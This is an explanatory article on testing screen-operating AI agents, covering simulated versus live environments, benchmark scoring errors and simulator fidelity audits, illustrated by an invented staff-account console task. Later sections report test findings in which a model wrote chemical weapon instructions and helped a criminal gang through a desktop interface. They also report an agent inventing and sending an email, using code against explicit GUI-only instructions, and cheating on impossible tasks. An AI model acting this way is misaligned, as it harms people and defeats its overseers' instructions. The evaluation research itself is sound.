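# Simulated and live testing of AI agents that operate graphical and web interfaces

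## How agents that operate screens are tested

Some AI systems, called agents, do office work through the screen, as a person does. A language model receives a picture of a web page or desktop, chooses where to click or what to type, receives the next picture, and repeats this until it treats the job as finished. Before a company gives an agent access to real accounts, it wants tests to show how often the agent gets the job right and what else it might change along the way. Most testing of this kind takes place in a simulated environment, or simulator, which is a website, desktop or console built or copied for the test, where actions have no effect outside it.

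*REAL* (Garg, VanWeelden and colleagues, 2025) presents working copies of 11 well-known websites and gives the usual reasons for testing agents on copies instead of live sites. Live websites change, so nobody can repeat a test on them exactly. Testers cannot make a live shop run out of stock or return an error on request, and an agent on a live site can spend real money. However, a test on a copy measures only how the agent behaves on the copy. Separate evidence is needed to show whether it behaves the same under deployment conditions, meaning the live system with its own data, people, permissions, safeguards and workload.

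### One task, step by step

In an invented example, a company uses an agent to manage staff accounts through a user-administration console, the web pages where an IT department creates accounts, resets passwords and controls what each person can open. The agent receives an instruction to remove access for Tom Barlow, who leaves today, but keep his mailbox for his manager. A good run might go like this.

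1. The agent receives a screenshot of the console's start page. It clicks the search box and types "Barlow".
2. The next screenshot shows one match. It clicks the name.
3. Barlow's record opens: account active, four group memberships, two devices signed in. The agent clicks "Sign out everywhere", then "Disable account".
4. A confirmation box appears. It clicks "Confirm".
5. The record now reads "Disabled". The agent opens the list of groups, removes all four memberships and saves.
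6. It opens the record once more, finds the changes there, and replies that Barlow no longer has access.

At every step, an agent observes the screen, decides what to do and acts, but the model doesn't operate the computer directly. Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, the developer documentation for its Claude models, describes an "agent loop" in which the model requests an action and the developer's program carries it out and returns the result. This repeats until the model requests no more actions or reaches a step limit. OpenAI's *Computer use* describes the same loop for its own models. Both companies' tools now let a model request several actions at once, such as a click, some typing and a screenshot, so an agent may act two or three times before it receives another screenshot.

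Garg and colleagues express the loop in notation. At step $t$ the system is in a state $s_t$. For the console copy, the state is everything it stores at that moment: accounts, records, settings, clock and session. The agent receives an observation $o_t$, which covers only part of the state, typically one screen, and chooses an action $a_t$. The system then moves to $s_{t+1}$ and produces the next observation. The test assigns a single result at the end, 1 for success or 0 for failure.

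Many errors arise from that partial view. Agents often skip the check in step 6. Anthropic warns that Claude sometimes assumes an action worked without looking at the result. Garg and colleagues describe an agent that had to put two items in a shopping cart but added only one, misread the page and checked out anyway. If the console session expires just before the agent saves, an agent that doesn't look again will report the job done even though Barlow still has all four memberships.

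### The five parts of a test

A test of an agent that operates a screen has five parts: the simulator's starting state, what the agent sees of that state, how the system responds to the agent's actions, the program or model that judges the result, and the agent's own configuration. Each can differ from deployment.

The starting state is the easiest part of a test to overlook. *REAL* fixes the prices, stock levels, messages, dates and time zones, and starts the agent already logged in, on sites without CAPTCHAs (the puzzles that websites use to keep automated visitors out). This makes runs repeatable, but also tidier than live use. A copy of the console might hold forty staff and one Barlow, while the live directory holds four thousand people, including a Tom Barlow in sales and a Thomas Barlow in the warehouse. An agent that always clicks the first match would score perfectly in the copy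 but could choose the wrong Barlow in the live directory. The live console also opens with a login page that requires a code from somebody's phone.

What the agent sees depends partly on how the testers connect it. *REAL* offers screenshots, the page's full underlying structure (the DOM), or the accessibility tree, a simplified outline of the page that screen readers use. Whichever view the agent gets, simulated sites tend to be cleaner than the live sites they copy, where a maintenance notice, for example, might cover the "Save" button. *WebForge* (2026), a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a scoring method) built on generated websites, adds pop-ups, cookie dialogs and network delays because "sterile" test sites leave them out. Akkil, Allaham and colleagues (2026), whose revised benchmark, *Emergence WebVoyager*, runs on live websites, point to less visible omissions, such as content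 embedded from another site or drawn as graphics outside the page structure.

A simulated system may also respond differently from a live one. In *REAL*, the same action in the same state always leads to the same next state, although testers can set a delay or switch on a particular error. On a live console, a second administrator may be editing Barlow's record at the same time, and the change may take ten minutes to reach the payroll system. The survey *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) reports that simulated web and desktop environments often model real users, system delay and interface changes poorly. Some copies also have more basic faults. In a pilot study for *WebHarbor* (2026), a collection of website copies that coding agents build and people then check, 14 of 26 sites had broken or shallow interactions, such as buttons that did nothing. Human reviewers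 had not yet had these copies repaired, so the figure reflects the limits of automatic copying more than the quality of the finished collection.

A validator is a program that checks whether a run succeeded by inspecting the final state. A model judge is a language model that does this by reading the record of the run, or sometimes only the agent's answer. *REAL* uses both: a validator compares the stored data before and after the run and requires every listed value to match exactly, while a model judge grades answers to questions against a written rubric. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) lists what other benchmarks check: OSWorld, a desktop benchmark, examines the final state of the machine and its applications, WorkArena examines records and fields in the business software ServiceNow, and AssistantBench compares a text answer with a reference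 answer.

A validator might check that Barlow's status is "Disabled" and his group list is empty. If the agent also deleted his mailbox, the run would still pass unless the validator checked for that too. A change that the task did not call for is a side effect. In deployment there may be no validator, and the manager may not discover the deletion until later.

The choice of judge also affects the score. *AgentRewardBench* (2025) compared automatic verdicts with those of human experts and found that rule-based validators consistently undercounted successes, while a GPT-4o judge overcounted them for nearly every agent. GPT-4o is now an old model, and anyone using a newer judge would need to check whether it overcounts or undercounts.

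Finally, test results depend on the agent's configuration, which consists of the model, its instructions, tools, screenshot size, memory, step limit and any safeguards. In *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite*, Gan, He and colleagues (2026) ran a small model, Qwen3.5 9B, on 165 tasks with and without a support routine that checks the effect of each action and keeps running notes. The model scored 18.8% with the routine and 13.9% without it. A company's test results may therefore not hold if it deploys the agent with a different configuration.

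By default, Anthropic runs classifiers that scan screen contents for planted instructions, though customers can ask to have the classifiers turned off. Its interface also adds a system prompt (standing instructions that precede the task) that describes the machine as a "sandboxed computing environment", even if the machine's browser is signed in to the live console.

### The simulation-to-deployment gap

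The simulation-to-deployment gap is the difference between what an agent does in a simulator and what it does under deployment conditions. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents*, give it a formal definition, which they take over from earlier work on reinforcement learning:

$$G(\pi) = \psi_s(\pi) - \psi_r(\pi)$$

Here $\pi$ is the agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions, and $\psi_s$ and $\psi_r$ are the same metric in simulation and in reality. If the agent completes 90 of 100 account tasks in simulation and 78 of the same 100 live, the gap is 12 points. *MobileGym* (2026) reports much smaller gaps for a phone agent, 1.7 points before training and 3.8 points after.

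Liu and colleagues trace the gap to four sources: observation, action, transition (how the system responds) and reward (how the test scores the outcome). These overlap with the five parts above, but their formula holds the agent fixed and changes only the world around it. Configuration is a separate part here because companies often change the agent's instructions, permissions and safeguards between test and launch. Their measured example involves models that call software functions directly, without a screen. GPT-5's error rate rose from 13.5% to 28.5% when requests arrived in Chinese instead of English, because models tended to copy Chinese words into fields where the software expected English ones. The example shows that a change in the input alone can double the errors, but it gives no estimate of the gap for an agent working in a console.

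The idea comes from robotics, where it is called the "reality gap". In *Noise and the reality gap*, Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey (1995) evolved controllers for a small two-wheeled robot in simulation, loaded them onto the real robot and compared the behaviour. The match was closest when the simulation contained about as much noise as they had measured on the robot, and worse with no noise or double the amount.

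$G$ depends on the metric, so one agent can have several gaps, and a small gap in task success is weak evidence that the others are small.

An agent can have the same average success rate in a simulated copy and on the live system but be less reliable over repeated runs on the live one. Suppose a company tests an agent on ten account tasks, five times each, in a copy of its console and on the live console. In the copy, where every run starts from the same state, the agent completes eight tasks every time and fails the other two every time. On the live console, it completes each run of any task independently with probability 0.8. Average success is 80% in both places, but the share of tasks completed in all five runs is 80% in the copy and, on average, only 0.8⁵, or about 33%, live. This second measure matters more to an IT department that must remove every departing employee's access.

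Published scores seldom show whether an agent's results are stable across runs, and Akkil and colleagues write that this is unclear for the original WebVoyager benchmark. In their own test, OpenAI's agent Operator scored 68.6%, while OpenAI had reported 87%. Both tests used live websites, which can change, and Akkil and colleagues also rewrote the tasks and scoring rules, so chance is only one possible reason for the difference.

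Unwanted behaviour also needs its own metric, for which the sign of the gap between simulated and live results has the opposite meaning. Suppose an agent never disables the wrong person's account in 200 runs in the simulated copy, but does so in 3 of 200 live runs. The gap is the simulated rate minus the live rate, or −1.5 percentage points. For a success rate, a negative gap would mean the agent did better live, but here it means the simulation failed to reveal a harm. The error may have been impossible in the simulation, for example because the copy's directory had only one Barlow and so no wrong Barlow to disable.

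A faulty simulator or a strict validator can make an agent look worse than it is, although many of the differences above have the opposite effect because the copy is tidier than the original. Dong and colleagues examined 150 runs that five benchmarks had scored as failures and found that 23 of those verdicts (15.3%) were wrong. In 16 cases the agent had done the task but the scoring program rejected it, and in the other 7 the task was broken. One OSWorld task concerned the battery percentage on a virtual machine that had no battery information. Gan and colleagues reviewed failed runs of GPT 5.5 under four configurations and found that the validator had understated the success rate by 5.45 to 8.49 percentage points.

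Neither audit covered runs that passed but should have failed, so their corrections could only raise the scores, and the validators' net error remains unknown. The problem also varies a lot between benchmarks. Dong and colleagues found no wrong verdicts in 24 runs on WorkArena, though that is a small sample. Of the five benchmarks, WorkArena has the checks closest to what a staff console would need, because it verifies results record by record.

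Faulty tasks limit the score that even a perfect agent can reach. *WebChoreArena* (2025) reviewed 229 tasks that three agents had all failed in WebArena, a widely used set of self-hosted test sites. About 134 of them had a mistake in the task description or reference answer, or a fault in the scoring, which would limit a perfect agent to roughly 80% on the 684 tasks under review. The shop-administration console, the site most like Barlow's, had the most annotation errors, with 21. When every agent fails the same task, it is worth having a person try it by hand before attributing the failure to the agents.

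## Choosing a test environment for the claim to be made

The test environment a company needs depends on what it wants to claim about its agent, because each claim needs different evidence. The company might want to claim that the staff-account agent can remove a departing employee's access, does so reliably, stays within its permissions, or is safe to release.

One successful run is enough to show that the agent can do a task, as long as the validator scored the run correctly. Measuring reliability takes repeated runs from the same starting state, so testers need an environment they can reset.

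Permissions are harder to test because the word covers both what the console allows the agent's account to do and what the company has told the agent to do. If the account can't delete mailboxes, a run in which none are deleted tests the console's access controls, not the agent. To test whether the agent follows an instruction not to delete mailboxes, testers need an environment where it is able to delete them and any deletion would be recorded.

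No test environment is enough by itself to show that an agent is safe to release, because that also depends on how much damage an error would do and how soon somebody would notice it.

| Environment | Can do the task | Does it reliably | Stays within its permissions | Is safe to release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saved pages | Single steps only | No, because nothing responds to an action | No | No |
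| Responses invented by a language model | No, because the invented system may accept anything | No, because responses vary between runs | Can turn up violations to check elsewhere | Helps find harms worth testing for |
| Self-hosted application | Yes, in that software | Yes, from a fixed starting state | Yes, if testers set rules and check for side effects | Partial evidence |
| Replica site | Yes, for the functions copied | Yes, including under chosen faults | Only where the copy has the original's access rules | Partial evidence |
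| Virtual desktop | Yes, across several applications | Yes, but long tasks are expensive to repeat | Yes, for files and accounts on the machine | Partial evidence |
| Enterprise console in a vendor's test account | Yes, in the real product | Yes, if testers can undo every change | Yes, with the same role and settings as in use | Strong evidence, but without real people or connected systems |
| Live site | Yes, as the site stood that day | Only with many runs, because the site changes | Only within tight limits, because violations are real | Needed before wide release |

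### Saved pages and invented responses

The test that takes the least work uses saved pages. *WebForge* describes Mind2Web as having 2,350 tasks from 137 real websites and scoring an agent one step at a time on stored copies of the pages. For the console, a tester could save the screens that a person passed through while disabling Barlow's account, then ask the agent for the next click on each. This would show whether the agent can find the right buttons. However, an agent that removed the group memberships first would lose marks even though that order is also acceptable. An agent that picked the wrong Barlow on the second screen would still get the right Barlow's record on the third, so the tester would not see the consequences of the mistake.

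At the other extreme, a language model can make up the system's responses during the test. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes an automated audit that works this way. An auditor model receives one of about 770 short scenario descriptions, writes the instructions and user messages, and invents the results of any tools the tested model calls. A classifier screens out needlessly unrealistic inventions, and another model grades the record. With three repeats of each scenario, the audit includes about 2,400 investigations per model.

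Building that many working consoles would be impractical, so the method suits a broad search for unwanted behaviour. It can't support a claim that an agent completes a task, because an auditor playing the staff console might reply "Account disabled" when the agent presses a button that the real console doesn't have. Anthropic also warns that the audit is far smaller than real use and is certain to miss some very rare failures. Its scores are averages, so they don't distinguish a rare, severe failure from a frequent, mild one.

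### Self-hosted applications, replica sites and desktops

Self-hosted applications are real software that testers run on their own machines. *WebArena* (2023) uses open-source programs that many live websites use, and fills them with data imported from real sites. It has 812 tasks, and its sites include an online shop and the shop's administration console. In one task, the agent must find Pittsburgh's art museums in a copy of Wikipedia, work out a route between them on a map, and write the route into a file in a code repository.

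*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) says the best agents score 35–45% on this benchmark, but that range is out of date. Anthropic reported an average of 68.0% for Opus 4.6 over five runs and listed 74.3% for WebTactix, a multi-agent system. Faulty tasks may limit even a perfect agent to about 80%, so the benchmark has little room left to distinguish between strong agents.

These scores support the claim that an agent can do the tasks, but they leave reliability open. Opus 4.6 solved 74.0% of the tasks at least once in five runs. Let $x$ be the share that it solved all five times. The average task had $5 \times 0.68 = 3.4$ successes, and each task in the remaining $0.74 - x$ had between one and four, so

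$$5x + (0.74 - x) \le 3.4 \le 5x + 4(0.74 - x)$$

and $x$ lies between 0.44 and 0.665. Anthropic's two figures are therefore compatible with an agent that gets two thirds of the tasks right every time, and with one that manages less than half.

Testers can also add company rules to a self-hosted application, as ST-WebAgentBench does with WebArena. *WebForge* reports that success on this benchmark fell from 24.3% to 15.0% when a run counted only if the agent had also obeyed the rules, so more than a third of the runs that completed the task had broken a rule.

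A replica site imitates one particular website, usually because its owner doesn't give out the software. Garg and colleagues made 11 replicas, including versions of Airbnb, Gmail and LinkedIn, with 112 tasks across the set. In one task, the agent must rebook the last place the user stayed in London, if it has at least 4.5 stars, and send the landlord a message that mentions the earlier stay. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got the best score, 41.07%, in April 2025. That model is now several generations old, so its score is a poor guide to how current agents would do.

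These replicas keep their data in the agent's own browser, which makes them easy to reset and run in parallel but unsuitable for testing permissions. A real staff console keeps its records on a server, which refuses a change if the account lacks permission to make it. In a replica without a server, testers would have to write the refusals themselves, and these might differ from the real server's.

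Some work involves more than a browser. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) runs agents on a virtual Linux desktop with ordinary office programs and 31 self-hosted websites. Its 108 tasks take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. In an expenses task, the agent reads a policy document, fills in an old-fashioned claims portal, and matches receipts against emails and bank records. A new email changes the task partway through, and the records contain an inconsistency the agent should ask the user about. A language model plays the user and answers only from facts the testers gave it.

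Claude Opus 4.8 had the best result in June 2026, completing 20.6% of the tasks. Its partial score, which credits each of about 27 checkpoints per task, was 54.8%. It scored 83.5% on OSWorld-Verified, a version of the earlier benchmark with tasks that take a person around two minutes. Disabling one account is closer in length to those short tasks, while going through a month's leavers across the console, the mail system and payroll is closer to the long ones. For account removal, the completion rate matters far more than the partial score, because an employee who has lost three of four group memberships still has access through the fourth.

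Long tasks also make reliability expensive to measure. The best configuration cost about $72 per task, so running the full set five times would cost roughly $39,000.

For some tasks, *OSWorld 2.0* also checks for harmful side effects. One agent uploaded a software project but published a secret key with it. Another saw that the machine had about 398 MB of disk space left and downloaded 372 MB of audio anyway, which filled the disk.

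### Enterprise consoles and vendor test accounts

Benchmarks for business software come closest to the staff console. WorkArena runs on ServiceNow, a platform for IT requests and other internal services, and generates 19,912 task variants from 33 templates. *SCUBA* (Dai, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) contains 300 tasks for Salesforce, a customer-records platform, written after interviews with people who use it. Some are administrators' tasks, such as adding a field that only marketing users can see, or determining whether someone with a particular set of permissions could delete account records.

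An agent's results on other software did not reliably predict its results on Salesforce. Agents that used open-source models and did well on the original OSWorld completed fewer than 5% of the Salesforce tasks. The best agent built on a commercial model completed 39%, and recorded human demonstrations raised the top score to 50%. Newer models would probably do better, but a company still shouldn't assume that skill on a general desktop carries over to its own console.

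Dai and colleagues ran these tasks in a test account that Salesforce offers, where the screens are identical to those of paying customers. Testers can't simply restart the account, and a full reset would mean opening a new one. The researchers instead saved the original configuration, compared it with the configuration after each run and reversed the agent's changes. They relied on knowing which settings each task should affect, so a change to any other setting might remain in place for the next run. This is a problem for a test of permissions, which has to catch unexpected changes.

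A company can use a vendor's test account to test an agent on the company's own tasks. The account runs the real product, including the server that enforces access rights, but starts without the company's staff records, custom settings or links to other systems. It may also lack features that the company pays for.

### Live sites

Testing on live sites avoids the problem of inaccurate copies, but the results can still mislead. WebVoyager has 643 tasks on 15 live websites. *WebForge* notes that 22.3% of WebVoyager's answers aren't fixed, so an answer that is correct one week may be wrong the next. It also compares two scores for the agent Browser Use: about 90% on WebVoyager, as reported by its developers, and 30% on Online-Mind2Web, where people judged the runs on 136 live sites. Both the sites and the judging differed, so either could have contributed to the drop. Still, 15 popular websites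 are a narrow sample of the web, and good results on them are weak evidence of how an agent would perform on an internal staff console.

Tests on a live console can also lock real employees out, so they need safeguards that a copy doesn't.

### Realism, repeatability and scale

*WebForge* describes the choice as a "trilemma" between realism, reproducibility and scale. Live sites are realistic but change between runs, while controlled copies stay the same but leave out much of the mess of real websites. Both are usually hard to expand because they need so much manual work. TheAgentCompany, a benchmark set in a simulated firm, took about 3,000 person-hours for 175 tasks, or around 17 hours each.

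*WebForge* claims to have resolved the trilemma by using four language-model agents. They plan a task, build a website for it using text and images from real sites, repair the site and add interruptions, and replay the solution in a browser. Of 1,260 candidate tasks, 934 passed the replay, and no person had to write or label any of them. The finished sites are self-contained files that open directly in a browser, so anyone can run the same test again.

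That covers scale and repeatability, but the case for realism is much weaker. According to an appendix, the sites have no server behind them and typically hold tens to hundreds of products, where a real shop might have millions. They can't faithfully reproduce data that must stay consistent between sessions, or two people changing a record at once, as administrators may do on a live console.

The evidence that *WebForge*'s scores carry over to real websites is thin. *WebForge* points out that a separate benchmark run by Browser Use ranks Gemini 3 Pro above Claude Sonnet 4.5, with GPT-5 third, much as its own results do. But three models can be ordered only six ways, so two unrelated tests would agree one time in six by chance. The models also differed slightly, since *WebForge* tested GPT-5.2 rather than GPT-5. And a matching order wouldn't show how far scores drop between simulation and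 deployment, because every model could lose 30 points on live sites and keep its rank.

Without human reviewers, it's also harder to tell whether an unsolved task is difficult or flawed. There were 107 tasks that no tested model solved, including 15 at the easiest level, and *WebForge* treats them as the hardest part of the benchmark. Replaying the solutions makes impossible tasks less likely, but it doesn't rule out misleading instructions or wrong reference answers.

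*WebForge*'s tasks are also a poor fit for questions about permissions. Only 13 of the 934 involve an irreversible action without an obvious warning, and Gemini 3 Pro got 3 of those right. A company could use the system to generate more, but they would still run on static pages. *WebForge* is therefore useful for cheap, repeatable comparisons between agents, but much less useful for predicting what an agent will do on a live console.

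### Matching the interface

Even an accurate environment can give misleading results if the agent uses a different interface from the one the claim concerns. On *OSWorld 2.0*, GPT-5.5 spent 78% of its effort on code, files and programming interfaces rather than clicking through the applications. An agent with only a browser and a staff console couldn't do that. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) ran the same benchmark but gave its agent a separate tool for shell commands, whereas the benchmark's main official runs typically rely on mouse and keyboard actions alone. It also used the agent's own model, Qwen3.7-Plus, to simulate the user and to grade the parts that needed a model's judgment, whereas *OSWorld 2.0* used Claude Sonnet 4.6. Scores from the two set-ups therefore aren't directly comparable, even though they come from the same benchmark.

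The interface may affect an agent's willingness to do harm as well as its skill. In the audit of Opus 4.6 described above, the tested model normally worked through text. Anthropic also ran a small pilot in which the auditor could give the model an isolated desktop with a word processor, a spreadsheet and other common programs. The auditor could prepare the desktop from the command line, for instance by adding files.

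The pilot showed some kinds of misuse that were absent or much rarer in text. In one investigation, the model filled a spreadsheet with detailed instructions for making a chemical weapon. In another, it helped with the accounts of a group strongly implied to be a violent criminal gang. Opus 4.5 gave similar results. Anthropic concluded that its usual safety training was probably less effective when the model worked through a graphical interface.

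The pilot is a good reason to test through the interface the agent will use, but it doesn't show how large the effect is. Anthropic kept it out of the audit's main scores and gave examples without reporting rates or the number of runs. The auditor also chose its approach as it went, so the desktop and text investigations differed in more than the interface. A half-finished spreadsheet may make a harmful request look like routine office work, and the pilot can't separate that effect from the effect of the screen itself.

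Another test in the same document bears more directly on permissions. Anthropic altered desktop tasks so that the intended solution was impossible, then recorded whether the model worked around the problem without asking. When asked to forward an email that wasn't in the inbox, Opus 4.6 sometimes wrote one from invented information and sent it. When a web page was broken, it frequently ran code or used exposed APIs, although it had been instructed to use only the graphical interface. Instructions discouraging such workarounds didn't stop it. In a comparable set of impossible coding tasks, a warning had cut the rate of cheating from 50% to 23%. The tasks differ, so this isn't a clean comparison of interfaces, but it suggests that a company shouldn't rely on a coding test to show that its agent will follow instructions in a console.

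Newer models may behave differently. In July 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5 cooperated with misuse less than any other model it had tested. The company would have to check on the screen whether that holds in a particular console.

### An environment for the staff console

If the company wants to claim that its agent reliably removes leavers' access and changes nothing else, the best main environment is a test account from the console's vendor. It has the console's own screens and access rules, and mistakes in it affect only invented people. WebArena's shop console is different software, and the ServiceNow and Salesforce benchmarks are more useful for deciding which models to try.

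The company would fill the account with about four thousand invented staff, including several Barlows, and give the agent the role, instructions and screenshot interface that it will have in use. It would also connect a test mail service, because without one the agent couldn't delete Barlow's mailbox, and a clean result wouldn't show that it would leave the mailbox alone. A program would export every record and setting it can reach before and after each run, and compare the full exports, not just Barlow's entry. Testers would undo all the differences before the next run, or open a new account if they couldn't.

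Each task would run at least five times. Some tasks would give the agent a reason to exceed its instructions. For example, it might be unable to remove Barlow from a group without first giving itself a higher role. The agent's account would need permission to change its own role, or the test would again measure the console's access controls.

The vendor probably won't make a session expire or a save fail on request, so the company would build a small replica of the few screens where those faults matter. It could also use a language model to simulate the console in a few hundred unusual situations, then rerun any worrying cases in the test account. If the vendor offers no test account, the company would need a larger replica instead and should limit its claim to the functions it has compared with the live console.

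Good results would support the claims about ability, reliability and permissions for the tasks and settings tested. Before calling the agent safe to release, the company would still need to test it on a few real accounts, with an administrator approving each change.

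## Checking a simulator against the system it copies

Before a company relies on an agent's score, it needs to know how the simulator differs from the live system. A fidelity audit checks how closely the two match in appearance, functions, responses to actions, data, permissions, scoring and any simulated people. Builders have mostly published measurements of appearance and functions, so a company will have to measure much of the rest itself.

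### Appearance

To compare appearance, testers open the same page in the original and the copy, at the same window size and in the same language. They compare screenshots if the agent works from them. If the agent reads the page's underlying structure, testers also need to compare the labels on buttons and fields, which can be wrong even when the screenshots match. A misplaced or unlabelled button makes the copy harder to use than the original, and leaving out banners and clutter makes it easier.

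Xie, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *WebAnything*, describe a system that rebuilds websites automatically from what a browser can observe. They compared its copies with those of *WebHarbor*, which people had reviewed, using 14 saved page states from five websites. WebAnything's copies scored higher on three automatic measures:

- Pixel similarity compares colours point by point. It was 0.92 for WebAnything and 0.81 for WebHarbor.
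- Structural similarity compares local patterns of light and dark. It was 0.79 against 0.63.
- Text F1 measures how far the words on two pages overlap. It was 0.85 against 0.26, but the researchers extracted the originals' text with JavaScript off and the copies' text with it on, so this gap deserves less weight.

Three annotators then compared both copies with the original without knowing which system had made each one. They judged WebAnything's copy closer in 12 of the 14 cases and called the other two ties.

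In *AppSim-Bench*, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026) showed matching screens from real and simulated phone apps to seven people, who had to pick the real app or say that they couldn't decide. They picked correctly in about 44% of 510 judgments on single screenshots and about 55% of 255 judgments on sequences recorded during use. Most of the other judgments were "undecided", so the simulated apps were often hard to tell from the real ones. When people did choose, though, they were right more than 80% of the time. Sequences may have been easier because they show how an app responds, or just because they give people more to look at.

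### Functions

To audit functions, testers list what a user can do in the original and try each item in the copy. If the copy lacks a function the task requires, even a capable agent will fail. The list should also include functions that the task doesn't need but an agent might use by mistake. If a copy of the staff console has no "Delete user" button next to "Disable account", for example, the agent can't press the wrong one, and its score may be too high.

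Xie and colleagues tested functions on the same five websites, with outside network access switched off. They report three measures, each with a different denominator.

| Measure | What it counts | Xie and colleagues' copies | *WebHarbor*'s copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability coverage | Planned capabilities that the copy offered and the testers tried, even if the test failed | 15 of 20 (75%) | 16 of 20 (80%) |
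| Executed-test success | Passes among the tests that could run | 19 of 20 (95%) | 23 of 23 (100%) |
| All-test pass rate | Passes among all planned tests, including those that the copy couldn't support | 19 of 30 (63.3%) | 23 of 30 (76.7%) |

So the same copies can score 95% or 63.3%, depending on whether missing functions count. The 63.3% is the share of individual tests passed, not the share of sites that passed every test.

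WebAnything's copies looked closer to the originals but passed fewer function tests. A difference of four tests on five sites is too small to rank the two systems, but it shows that a close visual match is poor evidence of working functions. A screenshot records one state of a page, and a search box looks the same whether or not it responds to typing.

*Safe and Scalable Web Agent Learning via Recreated Websites* (Chae, Park and Ritter, 2026) describes VeriEnv, a system in which a coding agent rebuilds a website and its database from screenshots. To check the copies, four graduate students rated 30 cases, with two raters for each. They scored appearance at 4.7 out of 5 and found that 90.3% of functions worked. Navigation and forms always worked, but filters worked in 88% of cases and search in 81%.

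An average can hide weaknesses that matter for a particular task. The Barlow task, for example, starts with a search. If faults in search and filters are independent, both work in only about 71% of cases (0.81 × 0.88). The raters still found 90% of VeriEnv's tasks feasible, probably because the system runs a program to check each task before using it.

Xie and colleagues later tested five VeriEnv copies to compare them with copies from their own collection. The VeriEnv copies passed 21 of 33 planned tests, or 64%. The sites and tests differed from those the student raters used, and neither result is a reliable estimate for all 149 VeriEnv sites.

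Some functions depend on components outside the copy. VeriEnv's page for New York weather returned a server error when offline because it still needed an external service. *Web$hell* (2026) ran only 789 of WebArena's 812 tasks because the copy of Wikipedia that the other 23 needed couldn't be downloaded. Leaving out such tasks is reasonable, but the score then doesn't measure work that involves the missing part.

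Whoever builds a copy shouldn't be the only one to check it. Xie and colleagues had a separate language model inspect copies that had already passed checks by the model that built them. In one case, the builder had reported no broken images across 25 pages, but the inspecting model found broken images on three archive pages of the same version.

The inspecting model failed 139 of 219 copies that the building model had passed. But only 39 of those failures came with concrete evidence of a defect, and the two models had often checked different versions, so these numbers don't measure the share of faults that a builder's own checks miss.

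In *WebHarbor*, human reviewers carry out every task on the copied site from start to finish. Each site goes through two or three rounds of review, which take one to two hours each. Even so, four agents scored 4.4 to 18.8 points higher on the copies than on the live sites. Faults in the copies may not explain the whole difference, because the live sites block some automated visitors and have changed since the tasks were written.

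### Responses to actions

A button can work in both systems but have different effects. To compare the effects, testers start the original and the copy in the same state, take the same action in each, and record what appears on the screen, what changes in the stored data and how long each change takes.

WebAnything collects part of this evidence by recording what the browser shows before and after each action. If disabling an account also emails the person's manager, a copy built from these records won't send that email unless somebody knows about it and adds it.

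The comparison of WebAnything and WebHarbor revealed several such differences. WebAnything's copy of the Cambridge Dictionary gave no clear message for a word that doesn't exist, so an agent might repeat the search, which it wouldn't do on the real site. WebHarbor's copy of Apple's shop kept the shopping bag after a restart but lost the login session. *WebHarbor* also warns that it approximates interactive maps and live tickers or replaces them with static versions.

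It is especially important to check that saved changes last, because Barlow's account, once disabled, is meant to stay disabled. Xie and colleagues could check this only when a copy had accepted the change. They ran one such check across WebAnything's five copies, and it passed. They ran three across WebHarbor's copies, and two passed. Four checks are too few to judge how well either system keeps changes.

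Delays matter as well. Testers can add them to a copy, but they first need to measure how long the live system takes to respond, including on a busy day.

### Data

A copy's data can make tasks too easy even when each record looks realistic. Testers should compare the copy with the live system on the number of records, how many look alike, and how many are old, incomplete or contradictory. A company can usually count these in its live console without copying anyone's personal details. It might find that 310 employees share a surname with a colleague, 45 have no manager on record and 12 belong to more than fifty groups, then give its invented staff the same pattern.

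Testers also need to check that a reset restores exactly the same data. VeriEnv's raters agreed with the validator's verdict in only 76% of cases, though the sample was small and the true rate could plausibly be from about 58% to 88%. According to Chae and colleagues, the most common cause of disagreement was a reset that filled the database with different random data, so the expected answer no longer matched what the agent saw. *Surfer 2* (2025), a report on a web agent, describes a related problem in WebArena, where changes left over from one task can affect the result of another.

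The original system also changes, so an audit applies only to the date it was done. Xie and colleagues tried to compare some copies with 12 pages on the live websites, but they could not use eight of the pages because the sites blocked access or showed pages for logged-out visitors. The live weather site's homepage showed Hong Kong, while the copy showed New York. A company has better access to its own console, but it should repeat the relevant checks whenever the vendor updates the software.

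### Permissions

To check permissions, testers log in to the simulator and the live system with the same role and try actions the role should allow and actions it should forbid. They record whether each system refuses, what message appears, and whether the server refuses the action or the page just hides the button. A simulator that is too permissive lets the agent finish tasks the live system would block, while one that is too strict prevents mistakes the agent could make on the live system.

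Logging in is part of this comparison. *WebHarbor* reports success rates for four small models on 226 WebArena tasks, with and without automatic login. The rates fell by 1.8 to 4.9 percentage points when the models had to log in themselves with a name and password from the instructions. The test didn't include codes sent to a phone, which would stop an agent unless somebody passed the code on.

Scoring also has to allow for actions the system refuses. If Barlow is a senior administrator whose account the agent's role can't change, the right result is an unchanged account and a report that the console refused the change. ServiceNow's *WebArena-Verified*, the documentation for a revised version of WebArena, describes codes that agents use to report the outcome, including one that means "permission denied".

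### Scoring

A validator can reject a correct run, accept a wrong one, or miss a side effect. Wrong rejections are the best documented. Dong and colleagues examined 23 failed WebArena runs and found that the scoring program had wrongly rejected 5 of them. In one, the agent had correctly listed five book recommendations.

Wrong rejections can also distort comparisons between configurations. Gan and colleagues ran GPT 5.5 on 165 tasks with a limit of 15 steps, then again with a limit of 25. According to the validator, successes fell from 49 to 43. After people reviewed the failures, the totals rose to 58 and 57. Most of the apparent decline came from the validator, so the original scores gave little basis for choosing a step limit.

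Loose text matching can also make a validator accept wrong answers. *Surfer 2* counts 176 WebArena tasks that require an answer to include certain text, compared with 45 that require an exact match. If a task asks which groups Barlow belongs to, and the validator looks for the names of his four groups, an agent that lists every group in the company would pass. *Surfer 2* also reports corrections to 71 tasks, with errors ranging from typing mistakes to faulty logic. Because the team that made these corrections was testing its own agent on the benchmark, somebody independent should check them.

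Validators also miss side effects. *ST-WebAgentBench* warns that an agent can delete the wrong record or invent an email address and still score highly on existing benchmarks.

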